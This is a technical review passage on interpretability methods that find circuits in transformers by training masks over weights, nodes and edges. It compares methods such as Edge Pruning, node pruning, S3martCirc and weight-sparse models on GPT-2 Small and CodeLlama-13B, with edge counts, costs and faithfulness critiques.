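In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network as well as the mask. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quote.

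Their unit, which they call a node, is a single number in the network's activations. They placed switches at four kinds of location:

- on each value an attention or MLP block reads from the residual stream, just after normalisation;
- on each query, key and value channel in attention;
- on each hidden MLP neuron, after its nonlinearity;
- on each value a block writes back to the stream.

One mask applies to all prompts and token positions. A removed node always outputs its average over the training distribution.

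Gao and colleagues give each node a parameter, initialised slightly above zero with a little noise. A step function keeps the node if its parameter is positive, and a sigmoid's derivative stands in for the step function's derivative during training. After every update, they clamp the parameter to the interval from $-1$ to $1$. At a temperature of 1, the sigmoid's slope at either end of this interval is still 79% of its maximum, so later gradients can bring a removed node back. Without the clamp, a parameter could drift to $-5$, where the slope is under 3% of its maximum.

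Training minimises

$$\text{task cross-entropy} + c\,k ,$$

where $k$ is the number of nodes kept and $c$ is the price of each node. Cross-entropy here measures how little probability the masked model gives to the correct completion. After training, a binary search finds the $k$ that just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. This $k$ sometimes differed substantially from the one at the end of training. Gao and colleagues also fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. They say they are unsure whether this is principled.

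The method is sensitive to its hyperparameters. For each pair of model and task, an automatic search called CARBS tried 256 combinations of node penalty, learning rate, starting noise and other hyperparameters. The early results were generally poor and the later ones much better. Trying so many combinations may also make it more likely that the search finds a small circuit by chance.

At every target loss, Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits by training masks than with a baseline that kept the nodes with the highest gradient-based attribution to the task loss. They plot this comparison but don't list the circuit sizes. They also tried pruning with hard concrete switches but could not beat their step-function method.

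Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models that predicted the training data equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a non-zero weight between two kept nodes. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quote and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies the quote's type to the end of the string.

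Another circuit, which decides whether a list should end with one bracket or two, has 7 nodes and 4 edges after manual clean-up. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all previous tokens. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list too early. The unpruned model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the mask didn't fabricate the circuit, because the predicted error appeared without the mask.

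In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated Gao and colleagues' main results but presented evidence that the pruned circuits do not match the models' true computations. Gao and colleagues also say that their circuits fall short of the strictest faithfulness tests.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) adapted these masks to image classifiers and corrected two weaknesses. The first was training on correct labels, which can produce a circuit that follows rules the model does not use. Zhang instead trained each circuit to reproduce the model's own decision about one class.

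The other weakness is normalisation, which divides a vector by its overall size before passing it to a component. Suppose a vector has 100 entries of size 1, and a mask sets 99 of them to zero. The root-mean-square size falls from 1 to 0.1, so the remaining entry becomes ten times as large after normalisation. A few kept nodes can therefore make up for many removed ones, even though every switch is fully on or off. Zhang prevented this by making the masked model divide by at least as much as the full model would on the same image.

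With these changes, a class circuit contained on average 15% of the unpruned classifier's 74,160 nodes. Circuits matched their models' decisions on about 90% of test images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size. To check whether the nodes mattered outside the masked network, Zhang deleted 70% of the classifier's weights, then restored some of those inside a class's circuit. This undid most of the damage to the classes overall, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. No mask was active during this test, so masking can't explain the recovery.

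However, deleting weights after training did not produce smaller circuits. At equal fidelity, the main pruned classifiers had slightly larger circuits than the original classifier. The small circuits in OpenAI's models may therefore depend on training with sparse weights from the start, though the two studies used very different networks.

### Switches on blocks, heads and neurons at once

A mask with one preset unit size may miss structure at other sizes. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) train switches at several levels together: attention and MLP blocks, heads, attention neurons, and neurons in both layers of the MLP. For GPT-2 Small they train 55,465 switches, one more than the total number of units in the table at the start of this section, so their "neurons" seem to include both hidden MLP neurons and output coordinates.

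A second copy of each activation comes from a corrupted prompt, and a hard concrete switch mixes the clean and corrupted versions. The loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\Big[\mathrm{KL} + \max\big(0,\; \mu - (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i P(m_i > 0).$$

The KL term compares the circuit with the full model. The middle term penalises the circuit until the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a margin $\mu$. After training, Haider and colleagues keep a unit if its switch is more likely than not to be above zero. If a block's switch is off, they also turn off the switches for everything inside the block.

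Their rounding rule adds a unit just above the threshold to the circuit at full strength, even though the noise-free switch value at the threshold is only about 0.1.

The table compares their results on GPT-2 Small with Edge Pruning's. In the pronoun task, the model has to predict "he" or "she" after a name, and in the year task it has to predict a later year.

| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP blocks removed | Hidden MLP neurons removed | KL from full model | Accuracy |
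|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| | Node pruning | 76.4% | 50.0% | 73.6% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| | Node pruning | 77.8% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Later year | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.044 | 97.0% |
| | Node pruning | 93.8% | 50.0% | 90.9% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

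Node pruning removed far more than Edge Pruning, but the comparison favours node pruning because Edge Pruning has no switches on neurons, and Haider and colleagues count a component as removed only when it has no useful connection left. Node pruning also ended with a much higher KL divergence on two of the three tasks. It produced a clearly smaller circuit at nearly the same faithfulness only on the year task.

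On the indirect-object task, the node circuit's average logit difference was 5.01, compared with 3.62 for Edge Pruning. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 in the full model, though on different sentences. The margin term could explain an increase, because it rewards the circuit for separating the two names whether or not the full model does. The mask also removed all attention from layers 8 and 11. Layer 8 contains two of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and Wang and colleagues found a head in layer 11 that lowers the correct name's score. Haider and colleagues infer that the task depends mainly on MLPs, but it seems at least as likely that this circuit does the task somewhat differently from the full model.

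Node masks have a clearer advantage in computation. An edge mask has to store every component's output separately, because each later component may receive a different selection of those outputs, whereas a node mask needs only the clean and corrupted residual streams.

| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 350 s | 6.3 GB |
| DiscoGP (Yu and colleagues' method) | 2,926 s | 17.6 GB |
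| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB |
| EAP | 21 s | 72.8 GB |

The figure for EAP is high because Haider and colleagues loaded the entire dataset as one batch. Node pruning of Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, also fit on a single 40 GB GPU.

### Three states instead of two

A keep-or-remove mask shows only which units are in the circuit. *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to learn what each unit does at the same time. Each attention head or MLP neuron gets three coefficients, $c_u$, $c_p$ and $c_f$, for "unimportant", "passthrough" and "functional". Passthrough units move information with little change, and functional units transform it. A penalty pushes the three coefficients to sum to 1, and a unit stays in the circuit if $c_p + c_f > c_u$.

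Training alternates between two stages. One selects nodes with a mixture of KL divergence from the full model and cross-entropy on the correct answer. The other assigns roles by measuring how much a node changes the similarities between tokens. If $S_X$ holds the pairwise similarities of the node's inputs and $S_Y$ those of its outputs, the measure is

$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{\lVert S_X - S_Y\rVert}{\lVert S_X\rVert},$$

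and each kept node adds $-c_f\,\mathrm{FI} - c_p/\mathrm{FI}$ to the loss. The functional role therefore lowers the loss more when FI is above 1, and the passthrough role does when it is below 1.

This similarity measure makes some sense for attention heads but is not very informative for neurons. A neuron outputs one number per token, and the calculation first scales every output to length 1, which leaves only the number's sign. A neuron's measured role therefore depends on which tokens make it positive or negative, regardless of how strongly it responds.

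Zheng and colleagues evaluate a circuit by removing it from the full model. On a task where GPT-2 completes three-letter acronyms, removing about 60 nodes reduced accuracy by 97.5%, whereas removing 60 random nodes had no effect. The best competing method, which corrupts one node at a time, found about 35 nodes whose removal reduced accuracy by 55%. This test shows that the model needs the selected nodes, but not that they can do the task alone, because removing a few nodes that every task depends on would also destroy accuracy.

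They attribute the improvement partly to learning roles and importance together. When they finished selecting nodes before assigning any roles, the accuracy drop on acronyms was only 4.3%. However, their settings for GPT-2 on this task list 60 training epochs and 60 warm-up epochs, and the warm-up trains only the selection stage. If the warm-up counts towards the total, the alternating stage never ran. The settings may contain a misprint, but the claim needs checking against the code.

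### What a coarse unit hides

A mask that keeps an attention head keeps every function the head performs. Earlier manual work on the acronym task found that heads 8.11 and 10.10 of GPT-2 (layer first, then head) can each both pass letter information along and promote the right letter at the output. S3martCirc labels 8.11 as passthrough and 10.10 as functional. Zheng and colleagues explain that the method reports a head's dominant contribution over many examples. A two-state mask would give even less detail, since it would mark both heads as on. Smaller units, such as attention channels or sparse autoencoder features, can separate some of these functions.

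Coarse units also don't rule out fabrication. In the earlier example with components A, B, C and D, the mask creates a new route to the answer by removing B and D whole, and a mask over heads or blocks can do the same. Such a mask has fewer possible combinations than a weight mask, but each removal disturbs more of the network.

A node mask also can't remove a connection while keeping the components at both ends. Suppose a head sends the same signal to two later components, but the task uses only one of these paths. The mask can keep both paths, but if the other path hurts performance, blocking it means removing either the head, which also cuts the path the task uses, or the component that receives the unwanted signal, even if the task needs that component for something else.

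The finished mask also cannot show which path mattered. Node pruning kept 34 heads on the indirect-object task, which allows up to 561 pairs among the heads alone. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks identify the necessary units but not which of them exchange information. OpenAI's sparse models largely avoid this problem because so few non-zero weights connect the kept nodes, but Gao and colleagues say it would be ideal to prune edges directly.

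## How does a mask over edges work?

An edge mask can cut the signal from one head to one later component and leave the head's other connections alone. An ordinary transformer has no place to put such a switch. Each component adds its output to the residual stream,

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + y_i ,$$

and from then on the stream holds only the total. Suppose component A adds 3 and component B adds 4 (single numbers instead of vectors), and two later components, C and D, read the stream. Both receive 7. A switch on A's output changes what A adds, but C and D still receive the same total. No switch on the stream can pass A's signal only to C and B's signal only to D.

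### A separate input for each reader

Edge Pruning solves this by postponing the addition. Bhaskar and colleagues rewrite the transformer so that the stream is a list of all outputs so far, $(y_0, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$. They call this a disentangled residual stream, a design they take from earlier work. Component $i$ then mixes its own input $x_i$ from the list:

$$x_i = \sum_{j<i} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big), \qquad y_i = f_i(x_i).$$

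Here $z_{ji}$ is the switch on the edge from $j$ to $i$, and $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of component $j$ when the full model runs on the corrupted example. The sum covers only components that come before $i$ in the network, so heads in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs.

In the example, suppose A adds 1 and B adds 0 on the corrupted prompt. If C keeps only its edge from A, it receives $3 + 0 = 3$. If D keeps only its edge from B, it receives $1 + 4 = 5$. With every switch at 1, both receive 7 again, so the rewriting by itself doesn't change what the model computes.

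Rearranging the formula makes the role of the switches clearer:

$$x_i = \sum_{j<i} \tilde{y}_j + \sum_{j<i} z_{ji}\,(y_j - \tilde{y}_j).$$

Each downstream component starts from a fully corrupted input, and each open edge into it adds the difference between the upstream component's clean and corrupted outputs. An edge whose signal is the same on both prompts adds nothing, so the size penalty will tend to close it even if the model needs that signal. On the indirect-object task, the two prompts have the same grammar but different names, so the circuit can omit edges that carry only grammatical information. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether corrupted activations are the right replacement.

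### One training step

Each step of Edge Pruning starts with a batch of clean prompts and their corrupted partners.

1. The frozen full model runs on the corrupted prompts, and the code stores the output $\tilde{y}_j$ of every component.
2. The full model runs on the clean prompts. Its output probabilities are the target.
3. The code draws a hard concrete value for every edge switch and every component switch. It multiplies them to get the effective $z_{ji}$.
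4. The masked model runs on the clean prompts. Each component mixes its own input, computes its output and appends it to the list.
5. The loss adds the KL divergence from the target to the Lagrangian term that controls size.
6. Backpropagation updates the switches' parameters and the multipliers, and leaves the model's weights alone.

The outputs $\tilde{y}_j$ always come from the full model, but the outputs $y_j$ in the fourth step come from the masked model, so they depend on which earlier edges are open. A typical run on GPT-2 Small takes about 45 minutes on one GPU.

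The gradient for a switch is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{ji}} = (y_j - \tilde{y}_j)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i},$$

summed over token positions, because one switch covers the whole prompt. Apart from its sign, this is the same product that EAP (edge attribution patching) uses to score an edge. The difference is where each method computes it. EAP does so in the intact network, while Edge Pruning recomputes the product at every step in the partial circuit that the other switches currently leave.

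### Counting the edges of GPT-2 Small

The standard count for GPT-2 Small is 32,491 edges. Each of its 12 layers has 12 heads followed by one MLP, so each layer adds 13 outputs. The embedding, the initial token vector, is one more output. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so each layer has 36 attention inputs.

Number the layers $\ell$ from 0 to 11. The heads in layer $\ell$ can read $1 + 13\ell$ earlier outputs through each of their inputs, so the number of edges into heads is

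$$36 \sum_{\ell=0}^{11} (1 + 13\ell) = 36 \times 870 = 31{,}320 .$$

An MLP also reads the 12 heads in its own layer, so the number of edges into MLPs is

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{11} (13 + 13\ell) = 1{,}014 .$$

The final output reads the embedding and all 156 components, which adds 157 edges. The total is $31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491$, and 96% of these edges lead into attention heads.

Other conventions give very different totals. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) lists 2,041 edges for the same model, which fits a graph in which all the heads in a layer share one input ($870 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 2{,}041$). Each edge into that shared input corresponds to 36 edges in the larger graph. A circuit of 256 edges would be 12.5% of the smaller graph but only 0.8% of the larger one, so two papers' sparsity percentages are comparable only if the papers count edges the same way.

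The count also explains why edge masks need so much memory. By the end of GPT-2 Small, the list holds 157 vectors for every token, compared with one in an ordinary stream, and each layer needs 37 mixtures of them. Bhaskar and colleagues accept this memory use because they see no other way to train switches on edges between distant layers. Haider and colleagues reduce it by pruning nodes first. Pruning edges among the remaining nodes then raised edge compression by 3.7 percentage points on the indirect-object task and 3.6 on the pronoun task, and it took little extra memory because most nodes were already gone.

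### The GPT-2 experiments

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks. They kept separate training, validation and test sets because a mask with tens of thousands of switches could overfit the examples used to find a circuit. Earlier studies had tested circuits on those same examples.

| Task | Templates | Training examples | Test examples | Edge Pruning's advantage in KL divergence |
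|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, simple version | 1 | 50 | 50 | Slight, and only at high sparsity |
| Indirect object | 30 | 200 | 36,084 | Large |
| Later year | 5 | 150 | 12,240 | Large |
| Pronoun after a name | Taken from earlier work | 150 | 378 | Slight, and only at high sparsity |

Each example was corrupted by replacing its names or years with those from another random example with the same template. The test prompts seem to come from the same templates as the training prompts, so the split mainly tests whether a circuit works for new names and years, and barely tests whether it works for new sentence structures.

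On the 30-template indirect-object task, an Edge Pruning circuit at 98.8% sparsity matched an ACDC circuit at 96.8% sparsity in both faithfulness and task performance. The ACDC circuit had about 2.65 times as many edges. If the full graph has 32,491 edges, the Edge Pruning circuit has roughly 390 and the ACDC circuit 1,040.

At high sparsity, ACDC's divergence on this task rose above 0.69, which Bhaskar and colleagues describe as worse than choosing randomly between the two names. A random choice has a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ from a model that is certain of the answer. GPT-2 Small is far from certain on this task, so 0.69 is only a rough threshold for chance performance.

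They then fixed sparsity at about 96.6% and varied the number of training examples, running every method on the same type of GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | 0.88 | 40,759 s | Not run | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.22 | 2,931 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

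ACDC took over eleven hours for 400 examples. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take nearly four months. EAP was about 130 times faster than Edge Pruning on 200 examples, but its circuits were much less faithful. They did not improve with more data, so the error seems to come from EAP's approximation rather than from too few examples.

Edge Pruning's run time is nearly constant partly because Bhaskar and colleagues always trained for 3,000 steps of 32 examples, or 96,000 examples in total. With a training set of 200, they used each example 480 times, and with 100,000 they used almost every example once. The run time would grow with the training set if they trained for a fixed number of passes through the data. The last column is still a fair comparison of run time, because at that size EAP also processes each example once.

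Comparing the methods by KL divergence puts EAP at a disadvantage, because Edge Pruning trains on KL divergence and ACDC uses it to test each edge, whereas EAP has to use another score. But Edge Pruning also did well on measures of task performance that it did not train on. Its circuits had the best logit differences on both versions of the indirect-object task and on the pronoun task.

The usual measure for the year task is the probability of later years minus the probability of earlier ones. A circuit can do well on it by always answering "99", so Bhaskar and colleagues added a measure that compares only the ten years after the given year with the ten before it. Edge Pruning also scored highest on this measure, so its advantage on the task probably doesn't come from always answering "99".

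They also compared the circuits' components with those of circuits found by hand. Edge Pruning did slightly better than ACDC on the indirect-object task and slightly worse on the year task. They gave little weight to this test because the researchers who found the manual circuits also removed one part at a time and could have missed interactions between parts.

The most faithful circuits were too large to draw. The year circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues show keeps about 75 edges (0.23%) and has a KL divergence of 0.40. Their pronoun circuit has a similar number of edges but chooses the right pronoun only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. For comparison, Conmy and colleagues converted an earlier hand-built circuit for the year task into 262 edges and measured a divergence of 0.078 on the original study's prompts. A diagram small enough to read may show a circuit that no longer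 does the task well.

### Why training the switches together can help

Scoring each edge separately can fail when the edges' effects depend on each other. Suppose two edges carry the same signal, and the component that receives it needs only one of them to work normally. Corrupting one edge in the intact network changes almost nothing, so EAP can give both edges low scores and drop them, which breaks the behaviour. ACDC would remove the first edge it tests, then keep the second because removing it as well would break the behaviour. Mask training can also keep one edge, because the gradient for one edge's mask value grows as the other edge is masked out.

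ACDC checks the increase in divergence from each removal against a threshold, so many small increases can add up. With a threshold of 0.01, fifty removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 all pass, and together they raise it by 0.45. ACDC also never restores an edge it has removed. In mask training, the loss reflects the combined effect of every switch, and an edge that is closing can reopen if later removals make it useful.

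Edges that cancel are harder for both of the other methods. Let A send $a$ to C and B send $-a$. Corrupting either edge alone changes C's input, so ACDC and EAP may keep both. Mask training can lower the two switches together. If both have the value $z$, the formula gives C

$$z\,a + (1-z)\,\tilde{a} - z\,a - (1-z)\,\tilde{a} = 0,$$

which is what C receives in the full network. Closing both edges therefore costs nothing and saves two edges. The random draws make this harder to find, because they usually give the two switches different values.

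The same freedom lets an edge mask create a false signal. If the mask closes only the edge from B to C, C receives $a - \tilde{a}$, which never reaches it in the full network. Unlike a head mask, an edge mask can do this while every other component that reads from B still gets B's signal. Edge masks are therefore better than head masks at isolating a real path, but they also make it easier to create a false one.

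Bhaskar and colleagues think interactions between edges explain why ACDC and EAP fall behind on the harder tasks. They suggest that judging edges one at a time works well enough on the single-template and pronoun tasks because the sentences or the possible answers vary so little. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The simple and full versions of the indirect-object task also differ in training set size, and Edge Pruning has the further advantage of optimising the KL divergence directly.

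### Units smaller than an edge

Several methods do more than switch each edge on or off. Like Edge Pruning, Taggart's *Gradient Descent Over Interpolated Activation Patches for Circuit Discovery* trains a coefficient on each edge that mixes clean and corrupted signals. DiscoGP masks edges and weights together, and *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) compares it with a version that masks only edges. The joint version can remove individual weights within a component as well as disconnect it, but masking weights also gives it much more freedom to build new functions.

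An edge can also have a separate copy at each token position. In the indirect-object example, this would distinguish a head's effect at the first "John" from its effect at the second. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 593,000 edges on average for GPT-2 Small on one set of indirect-object prompts. The number depends on prompt length.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead divide an edge by the content it carries. A head decides how much token $d$ attends to token $s$ from a score

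$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s, \qquad \Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

The second formula is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Each term is a channel that adds to the score when $x_d$ points along $u_k$ and $x_s$ points along $v_k$. Since the residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, every edge into the head splits into 64 parts, one per channel. Franco and colleagues call each part an edge–singular-vector pair.

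They count 10,296 edges in GPT-2 Small, which gives $10{,}296 \times 64 = 658{,}944$ pairs. The edges run from the 13 components in one layer (12 heads and an MLP) to the 12 heads in any later layer. There are 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, so the total is $66 \times 13 \times 12 = 10{,}296$. The number of pairs among 144 heads, $144 \times 143 / 2$, happens to be the same, but it includes pairs of heads in the same layer, which cannot send signals to each other. Taggart counts 9,504 possible edges between heads, and the other 792 edges run from MLPs to later heads.

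The total is lower than 32,491 because Franco and colleagues count one connection into each head instead of three. They also leave out edges from the embedding and edges into MLPs or the final output. Their method does not trace which earlier components caused an MLP's signal.

One method finds a circuit without training a mask. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each token pair on which a head focuses unusually strongly, it ranks the incoming pairs of component and channel by their effect on that attention, then removes the highest-ranked ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pairs become part of the circuit, and the method repeats the procedure on the heads in those pairs. It needs one pass through the model and no corrupted prompt, and it produces a separate circuit for each prompt. On the indirect-object task, these circuits averaged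 154 edges in GPT-2 Small.

The finer unit revealed a difference that an edge mask could miss. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the name to predict came first or second in the opening clause. Both groups used head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers, but the head received very different signals in each. When the name to predict came second, a language model described the main signal as marking the second item in a pair. When that name came first, the descriptions referred to more general sentence structure. These descriptions are suggestive at best. In a larger automated test, a second language model could use the descriptions of 63% of the GPT-2 signals to tell text where the signal was strong from random text.

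## How far has mask training scaled to models with billions of parameters?

GPT-2 Small can do few of the tasks people would like to explain. In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that it scored 92% on the indirect-object task, 0% on adding numbers of up to two digits, and 6% on multiple-choice questions about the color of an object. Llama-3.1 8B scored 96% on the additions and 92% on the color questions. Researchers have to train masks on larger models to find circuits for such abilities.

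The largest model with a published edge mask appears to be CodeLlama-13B, a code model with 13 billion parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks on it in 2024, and no edge mask on a larger model seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) still cites CodeLlama-13B as the scale that mask training has reached. Other recent work uses much smaller models. Zheng and colleagues trained node masks on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained edge masks on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and report their main results on GPT-2 because it is the only model that all the earlier methods support.

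### Boolean expressions in CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues chose a task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems for language models. The model must classify an expression such as "((not not True) and False) or True" as true or false. The original task has only 250 examples, so they generated 3,840 new ones for training, 767 for validation and 3,070 for testing. Each expression contains three to six truth values, with brackets nested at most three deep.

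They prompted the instruction-tuned model in two ways. The instruction prompt contains an instruction to evaluate the expression. The few-shot prompt has no instruction, only three solved expressions followed by the new one. They trained one mask with each prompt, then used both prompts to test each circuit and, separately, the set of edges the two circuits share.

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, few-shot | Exact match, instruction | Exact match, few-shot |
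|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Few-shot circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
| Shared edges | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

Exact match is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three points of the full model's accuracy on its own prompt.

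The circuits agree with the full model less than their accuracies suggest. The instruction circuit's accuracy is only 2.75 points lower, but it changes the model's answer on 10% of prompts. If both always answer "True" or "False", the circuit is wrong on about 6.4% of prompts that the full model gets right, and right on about 3.6% that the full model gets wrong. By the same calculation, the few-shot circuit corrects nearly a third of the full model's errors. A circuit that explains a model should reproduce its mistakes, so exact match is more informative than accuracy here.

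All the scores are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests that Bhaskar and colleagues tested on 400 prompts, or a multiple of 400, rather than the whole test set. With 400 prompts, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about two percentage points.

### Do both prompts use the same mechanism?

The 653 shared edges make up 62.7% of the instruction circuit and 45% of the few-shot circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share

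$$\frac{1{,}041 \times 1{,}464}{3{,}872{,}820} \approx 0.39$$

edges on average, so the overlap is about 1,660 times what chance would give. (Bhaskar and colleagues put it at over 1,700 times.)

Chance is a very weak baseline, though, because any two circuits that end in "True" or "False" may need some of the same edges near the output. A circuit for another task with the same answers, or a second run with the same prompt, would be a better baseline. In Bhaskar and colleagues' runs with different random seeds on GPT-2 Small, the number of edges shared by two circuits, divided by the number in at least one of them, was usually between 0.5 and 0.7. For the two CodeLlama circuits, the ratio is $653/1{,}852 = 0.35$. Without repeated runs on CodeLlama, it is hard to tell how many of the unshared edges are due to the prompt and how many to the randomness of training.

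The circuits also work to some extent on each other's prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that the few-shot circuit falls from 87.25% to 75.75% when they switch to the instruction prompt. The full model also does worse with that prompt, so it seems fairer to compare the few-shot circuit with the circuit trained on instructions, which scores 79.25%, a gap of 3.5 points. With the few-shot prompt, the instruction circuit trails the few-shot circuit by 12.75 points. It may lack edges that carry information from the solved examples, but the few-shot circuit has 40% more edges, which could explain part of the difference.

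Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that one mechanism accounts for a large part of the performance with both prompts. They think the model also needs additional components, because the shared edges alone score 19 points below the few-shot circuit with the few-shot prompt. They leave a full description of the mechanism to future work.

Fabrication could also produce some of this overlap. Both masks were trained on the same kind of expressions with the same frozen weights, so if training one mask can create a way to evaluate those expressions, training the other might create a similar one. The shared edges are somewhat better evidence than either circuit, because no training run optimized that particular set, and the circuit they form still answers 72.5% of the instruction prompts correctly.

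### Checking the edge count

CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers with 40 heads each, and its vectors have 5,120 entries. Each layer therefore adds 41 outputs to the residual stream and has 120 attention inputs. Counting edges in the same way as for GPT-2 Small gives

$$120\sum_{\ell=0}^{39}(1+41\ell) \;+\; \sum_{\ell=0}^{39}(41+41\ell) \;+\; 1{,}641 \;=\; 3{,}842{,}400 + 33{,}620 + 1{,}641 \;=\; 3{,}877{,}661 .$$

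This is 4,841 more than the figure in the results table. The difference is exactly the number of edges from the embedding, which has one edge to each of the 120 attention inputs in each layer, one to each layer's MLP, and one to the final output. So the table seems to leave out these edges, which the standard GPT-2 count includes. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhaskar and colleagues give the total as 3.88 million, which fits the larger count.

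The difference barely changes the sparsity. It would matter more if the embedding's edges had no switches during training, because every component might then receive the clean prompt's token vectors no matter what the mask removed. Checking the code for this would help anyone who wants to trace the circuit back to its input.

### What a run costs

Each CodeLlama run used 32 H100 GPUs for around 35 hours, or about 1,120 GPU-hours, and needed 600 GB of CPU memory. A typical GPT-2 run uses about 1/1,500 as many GPU-hours, though CodeLlama has only a little over 100 times as many parameters.

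Training lasted 6,000 steps, so each step took about 21 seconds. The batch size was 1, and the longest prompts had 64 tokens with instructions and 72 in the few-shot setting. Bhaskar and colleagues split the model's weights across the GPUs with a scheme in which each GPU normally processes its own examples. A run used 192,000 examples, or 50 passes through the training expressions, if the batch size of 1 applies to each GPU, and 6,000 examples if it applies to all GPUs together.

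Much of the difficulty comes from the list of component outputs that an edge mask has to store. At the end of the network, the list holds 1,641 vectors per token: the embedding and the outputs of 1,640 components. With 64 tokens and 2 bytes per number, it takes up

$$1{,}641 \times 5{,}120 \times 64 \times 2 \ \text{bytes} \approx 1.08 \ \text{GB},$$

compared with 0.66 MB for an ordinary residual stream. The corrupted prompt needs a second list of the same size.

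Two gigabytes is small compared with the 26 GB that the weights take up at the same precision, but backpropagation also uses intermediate results from every layer. If the code stores a new copy of the growing list at each layer, the copies take up about 21 GB for the clean prompt and another 21 GB for the corrupted one. The memory for these lists grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so a single final list would take 17 GB on a 1,000-token prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues saved memory with gradient checkpointing, which discards some intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass.

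Mixing the inputs also adds computation. Multiplying every edge's signal by its switch takes about 20 billion multiplications per token, compared with 13 billion for the model's own weights. In GPT-2 Small, the mixing takes 25 million and the attention and MLP weights take 85 million. An H100 could still do the larger model's arithmetic for one 64-token prompt in well under a second, so most of each 21-second step probably goes into moving data. Better engineering might therefore make these runs much faster.

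The number of edges will still be a problem for larger models. With $B$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, nearly all edges lead into attention inputs, and their number is roughly

$$3HB \times \frac{HB}{2} = 1.5\,H^2B^2 .$$

Doubling both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer multiplies the number of edges by 16. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) reduces this growth in DiscoGP, the method that masks edges and weights together. The paper found that trained masks had removed most connections from early layers to the query and key inputs, so it keeps only the edges into each attention input from the preceding $k$ layers and zeroes the rest. The edge count then grows with the third power of the model's dimensions instead of the fourth, and performance mostly holds up. However, the mask cannot keep a direct connection from an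 early layer to a much later head, even if the model relies on one.

### Ranking edges before training the mask

Bhaskar and colleagues also suggest saving time by running a fast approximate method such as EAP first. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They use EAP with a generous threshold to discard the least promising edges, rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1, and use them as starting values for the mask's parameters. Edge Pruning then trains the mask as usual.

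The table shows their results on the indirect-object task, using one H100 GPU and a sparsity of about 94%.

| Method | Logit difference | KL from full model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | Not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

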